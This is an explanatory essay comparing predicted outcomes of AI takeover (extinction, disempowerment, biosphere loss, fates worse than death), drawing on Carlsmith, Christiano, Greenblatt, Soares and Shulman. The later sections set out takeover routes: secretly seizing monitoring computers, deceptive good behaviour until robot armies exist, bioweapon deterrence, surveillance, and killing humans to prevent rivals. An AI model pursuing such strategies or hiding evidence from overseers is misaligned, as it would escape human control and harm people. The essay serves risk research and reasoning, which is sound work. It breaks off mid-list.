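# Extinction, disempowerment and worse: the different outcomes predicted in arguments about superintelligence

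## One warning, several predictions: the argument up to AI takeover

Many AI researchers think that artificial intelligence far more capable than people could escape human control, and that the result would be a disaster. They disagree about what the disaster would be. Some predict that every human would die. Others expect people to live on in a world they no longer run, and some worry about the destruction of most life on Earth, or about fates that people would reasonably consider worse than death. Public discussion tends to call all of these outcomes "doom". Researchers often use a single number, p(doom), for a person's probability that AI leads to doom, although the word has no agreed meaning.

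The subject reached a mass audience in September 2026, when several researchers at the leading AI companies published warnings within two days of each other. The warnings sounded alike, and journalists often reported them as one.

### What the researchers wrote in September 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that the people building the technology sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. He was describing what his colleagues think is possible, and he gave no probability.

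Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'...* carries the fullest text of his reply. He agreed with Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He rated the risk from present models as low. He was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Hubinger therefore named an outcome (every human dead), a period (ten years) and a minimum probability but, as GDN Online noted, did not spell out how it would happen.

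Samuel Marks, a colleague of Hubinger's, wrote that those developing AI think it could lead to "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". The words in brackets widen the claim to include similarly bad outcomes that leave people alive. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported Marks's sentence without the words in brackets.

Paul Christiano's warning differs most from Hubinger's. Christiano once led alignment work at OpenAI and later headed AI safety at a US government institute. On 9 September he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. In a statement that day, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) described a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He estimated the overall risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. If developers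 build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects humanity to lose control of it permanently, and "if that happens then most people could die". He makes the deaths conditional on the loss of control, does not say how likely they are, and refers to most people rather than everyone. The Next Web reported his remark that most people could die but left out the condition.

On 10 September, Chivers (2026) covered Christiano's statement in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, a short item for the news site Semafor. The item also included a remark by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who had told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction was a not unreasonable estimate. Hinton's remark fits the headline. Christiano plainly shares the alarm, but his statement is about control, and a reader of the headline would wrongly credit him with a forecast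 of extinction.

Some of the coverage did warn readers about this. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explained that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. A companion piece, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), called the word a catch-all for several paths to catastrophe, including terrorists using AI to design biological weapons. So the word covers different causes as well as different results. The arguments below are about the results of one cause, AI systems that act against human wishes.

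Critics of the warnings also conflated the outcomes. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, defined p(doom) as the probability that AI causes human extinction, and then listed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, at 10–25%. But the 25% that Amodei gave Axios in 2025 was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. Shendruk also described Hubinger's figure as a chance of destruction by 2030, which is close to Coxon's deadline, but Hubinger's deadline is 2036. Shendruk's main complaint was that nobody has data from which to calculate such numbers, and Hinton has conceded much the same, calling all such estimates wild guesses. But people can compare or debate guesses only if they are about the same event.

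Sceptics' claims need to be read with the same care. The AI researcher Gary Marcus told Business Insider that he took AI-driven cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. If he is right, Hubinger's claim is much weaker, but Christiano's is largely unaffected.

### The steps that the predictions share

Behind most of these warnings lies one argument, and it needs three terms.

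*Superintelligence* means AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which states the case for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explicitly includes economic, scientific and military abilities. A *misaligned* AI has goals that conflict with what its developers intended. An *AI takeover* happens when misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world, against human wishes. One system might do this, or many might do it between them.

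Misalignment is easy to confuse with malfunction. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, distinguishes the two. An AI built to make money on the stock market malfunctions if it loses money because it misjudged a share price, but it is still pursuing the right goal. A misaligned AI competently pursues a goal its designers didn't want. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and malfunction to an employee giving a poor presentation.

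The argument begins with the claim that companies will build very capable AI. Bensinger and colleagues argue that AI progress need not stop at human ability. They point to the board game Go, where computer programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest within about a year. Christiano expects fast progress because once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, each improvement will make them better at finding further improvements. He thinks this feedback loop could bring more progress in algorithms within six months than the field has made in nearly a decade, though he calls the evidence for this very uncertain.

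The next claim is that the goals of such systems will conflict with ours. Developers train a modern AI system rather than programming its goals directly. In much of that training, they try to reward the behaviour they want, and the system adjusts until it earns as much reward as it can. But the behaviour they reward can differ from the behaviour they want. If human raters score an AI's work, for instance, the work that looks good to them will mostly be good while they can follow what the system is doing, but may not be once they can't. Christiano worries that this kind of training could motivate AI agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence, in pursuit of goals that merely coincided with reward.

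The third step is that power helps with almost any goal, which makes a conflict of goals matter more. Money, computers, influence and continued existence are useful whether one wants to cure a disease or win at chess, so a system that plans ahead will tend to have reasons to acquire them and to resist losing them. Carlsmith calls this hypothesis instrumental convergence, and illustrates it with an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The researchers rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, yet the hiders learned to grab blocks and lock them in place as barricades, and to take the ramps away before the seekers could use them to climb over. The experiment was a simple game, and its designers were not trying to discourage such behaviour, whereas the developers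 of a powerful real system presumably would.

The last step is that the AI wins. Carlsmith says it might break into computer systems, earn or steal money, persuade or pay people, run many copies of itself, or take charge of automated factories. He also stresses that an AI that seeks power may not get it, since the outcome depends on how strong the opposition is, and the defenders may have capable AI of their own.

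### Multiplying the steps: Carlsmith's estimate

An argument in steps can be expressed using conditional probability, which is the probability of one thing given that another happens. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 40% chance of an AI takeover, and a 25% chance that everyone dies if a takeover happens. Her probability that AI takes over and kills everyone is 40% of 25%, or 10%. Ben thinks there is only a 10% chance of a takeover but is certain that it would kill everyone, so his probability is also 10%. They agree on the chance that AI wipes out humanity in a takeover, but disagree by a factor of four on both the chance of a takeover and the chance that everyone dies if one happens.

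Carlsmith built his whole report on this kind of multiplication. He was writing about systems somewhat less capable than superintelligence. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, and they make plans and understand how gaining power would help those plans. He broke the argument into six premises, all with a deadline of 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones hold.

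| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power against their designers' intentions are much harder to build than ones that would, and the latter still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
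| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives only the new overall estimate, so readers cannot tell which premises' probabilities he had changed.

He asked readers to treat these numbers as rough. Low and high values for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%. Using many premises can also bias the total downward, because people are reluctant to rate any one premise as nearly certain, and multiplying the probabilities compounds the effect. As a check, he recast the argument in three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admitted that he was by then used to his own figures. He regarded the six-premise result as a lower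 bound because it leaves out catastrophes that could happen in other ways.

The first premise is the most dated. In 2021 Carlsmith gave a 65% probability that such systems would become feasible within half a century. In 2026 Christiano thinks AI could take over all of AI research within several months to several years. A reader who now treats the first premise as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other estimates gets an overall probability of about 8%.

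Estimates can also refer to different steps in the argument. In *Paul Christiano*, a November 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarised Christiano's view as a 1 in 3 chance, if nobody slows down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. That figure is about what AI would be able to do if development continued at full speed. The 4% for one year in Christiano's September statement is his estimate with everything considered, including the chances that people slow down and that the systems turn out to be controllable. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't mean that his estimate jumped.

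### Where the argument stops

None of Carlsmith's six premises is about people dying. The fifth ends with people out of power, and the sixth is a value judgement that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilization could realistically reach, and he thinks permanent, unintended disempowerment very likely qualifies. Someone hopeful about the world the AIs would make could reject the sixth premise without disputing any prediction about deaths.

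The fifth premise also leaves open whether people survive. Carlsmith mentions mass destruction, "and even extinction", as one way in which AI might disempower people, but he also says that an AI's main route to power could be peaceful, for instance selling goods and services that people want. He compares the end state to the position of chimpanzees today. They still exist, but what becomes of them is up to humans, even though no single person or institution rules the world. "Disempowerment" in his sense thus covers a world with no people as well as one with eight billion, and 5.4% is in effect his 2021 estimate of the chance of AI takeover by 2070, whatever happens afterwards.

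Four outcomes could come after it, and their exact boundaries need more care than a sentence each can give:

- Human extinction: no human is left alive.
- Permanent disempowerment: humans survive but lose control of their collective future for good.
- Biosphere destruction: most biological life on Earth ends, whether or not the AI preserves some humans.
- An outcome worse than death: people or other minds are kept in a state that they would reasonably rate below dying.

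If AI could kill everyone only by first taking over, then extinction cannot be more probable than takeover, so Hubinger's figure implies a chance of takeover above 10% within the decade as well. If Christiano's irreversible loss of control amounts to takeover, then his 15% is the most that the chance of extinction by this route could be over the same three years. The chance could be much lower, so a person could accept his number and still think extinction very unlikely.

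Bensinger and colleagues, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Their argument follows the same steps as Christiano's up to takeover, but Christiano wrote only that most people could die. Their stronger conclusion requires a further premise about what an AI would do with the people still alive after takeover.

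## Defining the outcomes and testing the definitions

Whether an AI would spare people after a takeover depends partly on what counts as sparing them. Suppose it stored a scan of every human brain and then let the bodies die. Some people would say it had killed everyone, and others would say everyone had survived in a new form. The four outcomes need definitions that settle such cases, and so does "existential catastrophe", the broader term often used for all of them.

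### Existential catastrophe

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted dangers by how many people they affect (one person, a group or everyone) and by how badly. A danger is "endurable" if its victims can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills or permanently cripples them. He also counted a life sentence in prison and permanent enslavement as terminal, because both leave people alive but with little chance of the life they want. An existential risk is global and terminal, and threatens to "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is the event itself. The harm must be permanent, so Bostrom counted a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade as endurable, since humanity could eventually recover from it.

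He divided existential risks into four classes:

- Bangs: intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, whether by accident or on purpose.
- Crunches: human life continues, but humanity never develops into a far more advanced "posthuman" civilization. Society might collapse, for instance, after people had already used up the ores and fuels that are easy to extract.
- Shrieks: a posthuman civilization arises, but it is an extremely narrow band of what would have been possible and desirable.
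- Whimpers: a posthuman civilization arises and then evolves, gradually and irreversibly, until the things we value have all but disappeared.

Badly programmed superintelligence appears in two of these classes. In Bostrom's example of a bang, someone asks an AI to solve a mathematical problem, and it kills them by turning all the matter in the Solar System into a calculating device. In his example of a shriek, the AI takes over and carries out the faulty goals its makers gave it, but he doesn't mention anyone dying. Hubinger's extinction and Christiano's loss of control can therefore both be existential catastrophes.

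A future in which people live well but never leave the Solar System can also count as an existential catastrophe, because the definition compares an outcome with what could have happened, not with the present. By one estimate, a civilization starting from Earth could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If AIs took nearly all of that and left people the Sun and its planets, everyone might be richer and healthier than today, but humanity would still have lost almost all of its potential. Someone who reserves "doom" for mass death can therefore give a low p(doom) while thinking an existential catastrophe very likely.

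Whether the outcome is an existential catastrophe also depends on what the AIs do with the rest of the universe. They too are intelligent life that originated on Earth, so if they made something wonderful of those galaxies, the potential of such life might not be lost. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, reaches a similar conclusion by testing a series of definitions. She starts with the extinction of the human species, then narrows this to premature extinction, because humanity must die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down. Our descendants might evolve into another species, or AI might replace us, but neither need be a catastrophe if the successors are intelligent and sentient. Nor would it be a catastrophe if Earth became uninhabitable after people had settled comfortably on other planets. She arrives at the premature extinction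 of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

She then finds this too narrow, because it leaves out futures that seem about as bad, such as a permanent world dictatorship under which most people live miserably. So she calls any event that is nearly as bad as premature extinction, or worse, an existential catastrophe. As she acknowledges, this works only if premature extinction is enormously bad, which some philosophers dispute. For example, those who put much more weight on preventing suffering than on creating happiness are less likely to think it is that bad.

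Nobody has fixed how large a loss must be to count as drastic. When the podcaster Daniel Filan put a similar definition to Christiano in 2021, Christiano replied that he had no precise threshold and often thought about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that would be lost. He guessed that failure to align AI made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. This figure is an expected loss, not a probability of extinction or takeover, and it already allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If alignment failed as badly as possible, he expected a loss close to 100%, though probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth.

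In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object that any definition based on lost value ties the field to one group's values. They want researchers to study these risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. Their objection applies much more strongly to "existential catastrophe" than to "extinction", because people who disagree about whether the end of humanity would be bad can still agree on whether it has happened.

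Some writers have avoided the problem by narrowing the term. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk", the usual abbreviation of existential risk, to mean only extinction caused by AI. He relies on this definition when he says that if mathematicians could lower the probability of x-risk by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, about 0.1% of everyone alive. The calculation would be wrong for existential risk in Bostrom's sense, since some existential catastrophes kill nobody. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), an academic review, gives the broad definition but then treats existential risk and extinction risk as interchangeable, because it discusses only scenarios related to extinction. Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint that "existential" is an odd word for events that don't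 threaten anyone's existence, but she keeps it for continuity with earlier work.

### Death and extinction

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, defines extinction much more exactly in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. His definition relies on a meaning of death that differs from the ordinary one in two ways.

Greenblatt counts someone as dead, even if their body is alive, when an AI alters them without their informed consent and the change either makes them an extremely different person or is one they would consider about as bad as dying. His example is an AI that rewires everyone's brain to be highly approving of it. *Uploading* means scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer. Greenblatt doesn't count this as death, even though the person no longer has a body, if they consent or would be fine with it on reflection. He does count it as death if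 they would object, even if only because of what happens to them after the upload.

His definition counts humanity as extinct if an AI takeover causes every human in the universe to be dead in this sense within 300 years. He makes an exception for people who choose, with full information, to stop existing or become something very inhuman when they could have carried on. He also excludes humans whom an AI might later simulate or create, if they have no real connection to the people alive now.

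Greenblatt's definition of takeover is also strict. It excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with people, if the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. If AIs honestly bought up the world, Carlsmith could call the result disempowerment, because he allowed for peaceful routes to power. But Greenblatt would not call it a takeover, so his estimates of what follows a takeover would not apply.

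Extinction requires everyone to die, so its probability is a poor guide to how many people would die in other outcomes. A takeover that left 10,000 survivors would kill more than 99.999% of the population without causing extinction. Greenblatt therefore gives a separate figure for expected deaths, which is the average share of people killed, weighted by the probability of each outcome.

### Disempowerment, other life, and fates worse than death

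Permanent disempowerment covers a wide range of futures in which people survive. These futures differ on two measures, the share of the available resources that people keep and how far people govern themselves. Disempowerment is slight if AIs permanently keep some of the reachable universe, but people keep a large part of it and run their own affairs there. It is severe if people keep only a trivial share, or if AIs decide how they live. Disempowerment can be severe on only one measure. For example, a free and prosperous humanity with a single star has lost almost all its resources but still governs itself, at least at home. In a reply to Greenblatt, Nate Soares (writing as So8res) expects disempowerment to be severe on both measures. He thinks a rogue superintelligence would, at best, leave humanity in a position like that of zoo animals.

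People can own resources on paper without controlling them. In his interview with Filan, Christiano described a world gradually going wrong. He compared the people in it to a very rich person whose instructions to subordinates never seem to have any effect, and who can't find out what is going on or whom to hold accountable. Judged by their bank balances, these people would be only slightly disempowered or not at all, but they would have lost control of the future.

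It is also hard to know that a loss of control is permanent. Greaves gives the example of a world dictatorship that comes to power with the help of AI. Even if it looked certain to last, people living just after the takeover could not rule out that it would soon collapse. If a catastrophe requires an actual loss of most of the future's value, they could not be sure that one had happened. She prefers a definition based on expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Under that definition, a takeover that makes almost all good futures very unlikely is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, even if it is later reversed by luck.

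The standard definition of existential risk largely leaves out the destruction of the biosphere. Bostrom listed threats to biodiversity among the endurable risks, and he left them off his list of bangs because he thought biodiversity loss too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster. If an AI destroyed most life on Earth but humanity recovered fully, that would not be an existential catastrophe in his sense. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI truly indifferent to sentient life would destroy all the sentient life that originated on Earth, not just humans. Showing that an AI would have a reason to keep humans in particular could rebut the part of his prediction about humans, but it would give no reason to think that other species would survive.

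An outcome worse than death is easy to confuse with a *suffering catastrophe*, which is defined by the total amount of suffering rather than by how bad life is for each individual. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, a forum post, uses a 2017 definition of suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all that has existed on Earth so far. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that focuses on the subject, later changed this to suffering that is significant relative to the amount expected in the future. A former member of the group explained that the old wording could have covered a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants occasionally had headaches. An AI that tortured a thousand people would inflict a fate worse than death on each of them without causing a suffering catastrophe. A suffering catastrophe could also happen with no humans left, if an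 AI ran huge numbers of simulated minds that suffered.

Greenblatt's definition of death overlaps with these fates, because he counts people as dead if an AI has changed them, without their consent, in a way they would consider worse than dying. His death estimates therefore include some people who are still conscious and suffering.

### The hard cases

In a December 2025 poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, readers saw eleven scenarios, ordered roughly from worst to mildest, and chose the mildest one they would still call doom. About 80% of the 21 people who answered did not count disempowerment as doom. The scenarios are useful for testing the definitions because many of them lie between the obvious cases.

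The poll's two worst scenarios are a suffering catastrophe and human extinction. Inequality grows in the two mildest, but in one nobody becomes worse off, and in the other everyone becomes much better off. None of the four outcomes occurs in either mild scenario, so long as people keep control of humanity's expansion into space. The poll's author added that condition to both scenarios later, because without it either could be a case of comfortable disempowerment.

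In one scenario, AI keeps about a thousand people alive in a space station forever. This is not extinction by Greenblatt's definition, which requires every human to be dead, but it is by the definition used in one forecasting tournament, a population below 5,000. Either way, the people in the station are severely disempowered. If the AI also made them miserable enough, they would suffer a fate worse than death, but the scenario leaves this open.

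In another, AI shelters a thousand people in a bunker while its rapid expansion overheats the Earth, and humans eventually repopulate the planet. If everyone outside the bunker dies, only about one person in eight million survives. The death toll is almost the same as in extinction, but humanity continues. This could also be an existential catastrophe, depending on what happens after people return to the surface. If the AI keeps the rest of the universe and does nothing of value with it, humanity's recovery on Earth doesn't make up for the loss.

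In a related scenario, an AI freezes people before the Earth overheats and thaws them after the planet recovers. Greenblatt's written definition has no rule for freezing, but his rule for uploads suggests that people have not died if they wake up unharmed and, on reflection, don't mind what happened. It also suggests that the AI has killed anyone it never revives. If everyone were still frozen at the 300-year deadline, nobody could yet say whether humanity was extinct. In this scenario, an AI could also destroy most other life on Earth without killing any people.

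Four scenarios remain. In the first, AI kills 10% of humanity and takes control. In the second, it kills 10% but humans stay in charge. In the other two, it takes control without killing anyone and stops people from settling space or building a rival AI, either through a surveillance state or with a light touch, while human welfare rises rapidly. All but the second involve disempowerment. The second, in which about 800 million people die, is a global catastrophe by any reasonable standard, but it is not one of the four defined outcomes, and it is not an existential catastrophe if humanity recovers.

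The poll leaves out some harder cases. Greenblatt has suggested that an AI might preserve people because aliens would pay for them. In one version of this idea, the AI would store backups of human minds and sell them. Soares replied that the traditional concept of death "gets dodgy" here. Aliens might buy several copies of the same person, run the first copy only billions of years from now, or distort the mind before restoring it. Under Greenblatt's definition, a person is dead if the aliens distort them beyond recognition without consent, or if they would object on reflection to being stored and sold. It is unclear whether someone who would welcome a faithful revival in a billion years also counts as dead. Soares expects most versions of the plan to include a step that most people would call death. He considers these versions too exotic to deserve a caveat when explaining the basic danger,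 though he is happy to acknowledge that some people think they are likely.

Consent is a weak point in this test. An AI might offer people a choice between dying, living in a cramped shelter, and being uploaded into great luxury. Most might choose the upload and later be glad they did. Greenblatt could then say they had survived, but someone who thinks an uploaded copy is not the original person, or that consent under such pressure isn't free, would say the AI had killed them.

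An AI might also replace humanity with an altered copy. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes expects that an AI with a distorted concern for humans would usually simulate crude human-like figures that constantly praise its work. If the AI had killed the real people first, humanity would be extinct, since the figures don't continue anyone's life. Greenblatt would also count humanity as extinct if the copies were happy and lifelike but the AI had made them from scratch. Greaves might not call extinction in that second case an existential catastrophe, because she thinks that intelligent, sentient successors with good lives could make up for the loss of our species.

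Finally, suppose that AIs kill nobody but prevent any more births. Unless lifespans grew longer, the last people would die in little more than a century. This counts as extinction caused by the takeover, even though everyone dies of natural causes. A slower decline to extinction would not meet the definition if it ended after Greenblatt's deadline. For example, if each couple had one child, the population would halve every generation, and some 8 million people would still be alive after 300 years, or about ten generations.

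The answer also changes if people die out because they choose to have no children. Greenblatt does not count this as extinction if they decide with full information. Bostrom thought such a decision extremely unlikely, but wrote that collective suicide should count as an existential disaster if it were a mistake, and not if it really were better not to exist. If people understood all the facts and still chose wrongly, the result would therefore be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition but not extinction by Greenblatt's.

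### Why the outcomes do not form a single scale

The poll ranked the deaths of 10% of humanity without an AI takeover as worse than a takeover that kills nobody. Most people would probably agree, since 10% of humanity is hundreds of millions of people. Bostrom's definition could easily reverse the order, because humanity can recover from the deaths but may never recover from the takeover. The poll's author expected some readers to disagree with the ranking and asked them to explain how they disagreed.

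An outcome that is worse for humans is not always worse for other life. An AI could kill every human with an engineered disease that left most other species alone. It could also keep people alive in shelters while its industry boiled the oceans, and Greenblatt notes that a very small motivation to keep humans alive would not necessarily stop it from boiling them.

| Scenario | Are people alive? | Who is in control? | Does other life survive? |
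|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over with a disease that kills every human | No | AI | Mostly |
| AI industry overheats the Earth and kills everyone | No | AI | Mostly not |
| A thousand people shelter in a bunker while the Earth overheats | A thousand | AI | Mostly not |
| AI freezes everyone, then revives them when the Earth recovers | Yes | AI | Mostly not |
| AI takes over without bloodshed, and human welfare rises | Yes | AI | Yes |
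| AI kills 10% of people but does not take control | 90% of them | Humans | Mostly |

The answers don't show how well the survivors live. *Venn diagrams* points out that a catastrophe doesn't have to involve a sudden rise in deaths, and that people might even welcome a permanently bad society because they share its deeply flawed ideology. A takeover that kills nobody and leaves the forests standing could be the mildest in the table or, if the AI wanted people to suffer, worse than those in which everyone dies.

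## Killing people to take power or to keep it

An AI might kill people, even without hating them, because it is easier to take over the world or stay in control of it with fewer people in the way. Bensinger and colleagues compare such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which captures pieces because captures help it win.

This reasoning leads to mass death only if four things are true:

- People still threaten the AI or stand in its way.
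- Killing them is cheaper or safer for the AI than guarding them.
- The AI has the means to kill on that scale.
- The AI can run and repair its own power stations, factories and computers without human workers.

While people still mine an AI's metals and repair its power lines, the AI could not survive killing everyone. Once robots do that work, it will probably be so strong that people can hardly harm it. An AI would therefore have reason to cause extinction to take or keep power only if it could manage without people but was not yet safe from them. Killing a large part of the population is easier to explain, since the survivors could keep the machines running.

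### Early and late takeovers

The researcher Carl Shulman described two kinds of takeover in Patel's 2023 interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. In one, patient AIs secretly gain control of the computers on which developers train and monitor them, then behave well while people build robot factories and automated armies. The takeover itself may consist only of the army ignoring an order. The death toll could be low, because people would have nothing left to fight with.

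An AI might not be able to wait that long, because its developers could discover the plot or replace it with a newer model. If it acts before the robots exist, it has to rely on methods that need more knowledge than equipment. Shulman's main examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons. An AI that could credibly threaten to kill most of humanity would have a deterrent like that of nuclear powers, so a government might not dare to destroy the AI's data centres even if it knew which ones to target. Shulman also imagined an AI that released a disease and protected only those who surrendered.

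An AI that makes threats gains most if people give in. It may also want human allies. Shulman pointed to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which local groups hostile to the Aztecs made up the overwhelming majority of the forces that overthrew them. Greenblatt notes in his Redwood Research piece that an AI might kill fewer people to keep allies for a transitional period. But people may refuse to give in, and he adds that failed takeover attempts could also kill many.

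People could threaten the AI in return, for instance with nuclear war. Shulman doubted this would deter it as well as it deters governments. Training constantly creates and destroys copies of an AI, so its goals may not include the survival of any particular copy. If it had a hidden site from which it could rebuild an industrial economy, it might accept a war that killed everyone. An AI with such a site is the clearest case of one that can do without people but still has reason to fear them. Shulman said building the site would be a very extreme technological demand, because making computer chips now depends on huge supply chains.

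### The rival-superintelligence argument

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that people would remain a threat to a superintelligence even after it had defeated them, because they had built one and could build another that might match it. He says that killing them would probably be easier than securing all of the AI's infrastructure against whatever they built next. He thinks it would also be much easier than monitoring everyone closely enough to stop them, since people would try to outwit the monitoring. Bensinger and colleagues make the argument more cautiously, writing that an AI is likely to eliminate all its rivals if it has an easy way to do so.

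Shulman replied in the comments that guarding people would take almost no resources. An AI society could assign several superintelligent police to every human, and the energy needed would not be large compared with what human bodies use. The police would just be more copies of the AIs and robots that already protected everything else, with no special technology needed.

Whether policing people would take much of an AI's energy depends on how much it already has. A resting human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 0.8 terawatts. If policing them took the same amount again, an AI that had spread through the Solar System would need only about two thousandths of a trillionth of the Sun's output to do it. But an AI that had just seized the world's power stations would need nearly a quarter of the electricity that the world generates today.

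But a newly victorious AI might not have to watch everyone so closely. Shulman told Patel that the world's smartphones already contain enough cameras and microphones to monitor every human, and that large data centres are easy to identify. An AI trying mainly to prevent a rival AI could start by seizing the data centres and chip factories. Better software might eventually let people build a rival with much less hardware, but by then the first AI would be stronger too.

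Soares replied to Shulman and other critics that his post was about an AI completely indifferent to people. Such an AI has no reason to use even a trillionth of its resources to keep people alive if killing them would take less. Shulman's reply therefore shows that a very small reason to spare people would outweigh the danger they pose, but not that an AI would have such a reason. Killing everyone would also take resources, since an AI would have to find people in the most remote places on Earth.

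### Weak AIs and AIs at war

In a comment on the same post, Christiano agreed that killing most humans might be the easiest way to win a conflict, but thought this much more plausible for weak AIs. A weak AI may have to carry out its threats before people back down, or may have no way to be sure that people are harmless except by killing them. A strong AI has better options. Even a moderately advanced civilization, he wrote, could use far less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to far below one in a billion.

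Christiano was more worried about war between AIs. Suppose two groups of AIs have equally large industries, and each doubles its factories every week. If one group pauses for a week to move people to safety while its rival doubles, its share of the total falls from half to a third, and it may lose the war as a result. A single AI with no rivals could pause for the same week and lose only a minute share of the resources it will eventually control. When he wrote the comment, Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover.

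Soares replied that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources, and suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it is for one AI to gain a decisive advantage. If it is fairly easy, as Soares thinks, there may be no long war between AIs that kills people. But an AI with such an advantage could also police people easily, which weakens his own argument about rivals. His prediction of extinction would then depend mostly on people dying as a by-product of industry. Bensinger and colleagues expect those deaths even if the AI is too powerful to regard humans as a threat.

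Greenblatt expects less powerful AIs to kill a larger share of the population to gain or keep power, because they would find it harder to make victory nearly certain by other means. More capable AI may therefore kill fewer people for this reason, even though it is more likely to win. He adds that many separate rogue AIs would make mass death more likely, since only one of them has to benefit from, say, a pandemic. If there is a takeover and industry doesn't cause extinction afterward, he puts the chance that killing for power does at 5%.

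Competition could also protect people. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) models an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and chooses whether to trade with people or steal from them. If people can flee to a rival AI's territory, the AI steals less to avoid driving them away. If they can't flee, a patient AI still leaves them part of what they produce, because they will then produce more for it to take later. Even an AI with no long-term stake in humanity may pay for goods in advance if people refuse to make more than they need to survive. People are worse off in each of these cases than in the one before. The worst result occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor escape it, and the AI cares only about the short term.

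Thompson assumes throughout that people make things worth taking. Bensinger and colleagues expect this to stop being true. An AI that can run its own industry would have little use for human output, so a threat to stop work would have no effect on it. People likewise did not go on trading with horses once cars had replaced most of them. Thompson's model fits best while AIs still need human workers, but during that period an AI could not kill everyone without losing the workers it needs.

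### From billions of deaths to extinction

An AI that kills to gain power has no obvious reason to kill everyone. It can stop when the survivors are too few or too disorganised to resist. Even Soares's argument about rivals doesn't clearly require extinction, because a few thousand people in remote valleys could not make advanced chips.

Killing everyone would also be difficult. RAND, an American research organization with a long history of work on nuclear strategy, published a study of the question in 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explained the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill every human through nuclear war, disease or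 climate change, and left aside whether it would try.

They concluded that nuclear war would probably not be enough, even if an AI launched every one of the world's 12,000-plus warheads. People live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

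The team did consider engineered disease a plausible extinction threat, although even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. Vermeer says a few thousand people could eventually restore the species. An AI might get closer to 100%, but it would still have to reach communities that isolated themselves as soon as they understood the danger.

Speeding up ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, because people could move, as far as the poles if necessary. The researchers did find that an AI could make the whole planet uninhabitable by releasing much more powerful greenhouse gases on an industrial scale, but it would have to evade international monitoring to do so.

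Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident, and that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems needed, such as weapons or chemical plants;
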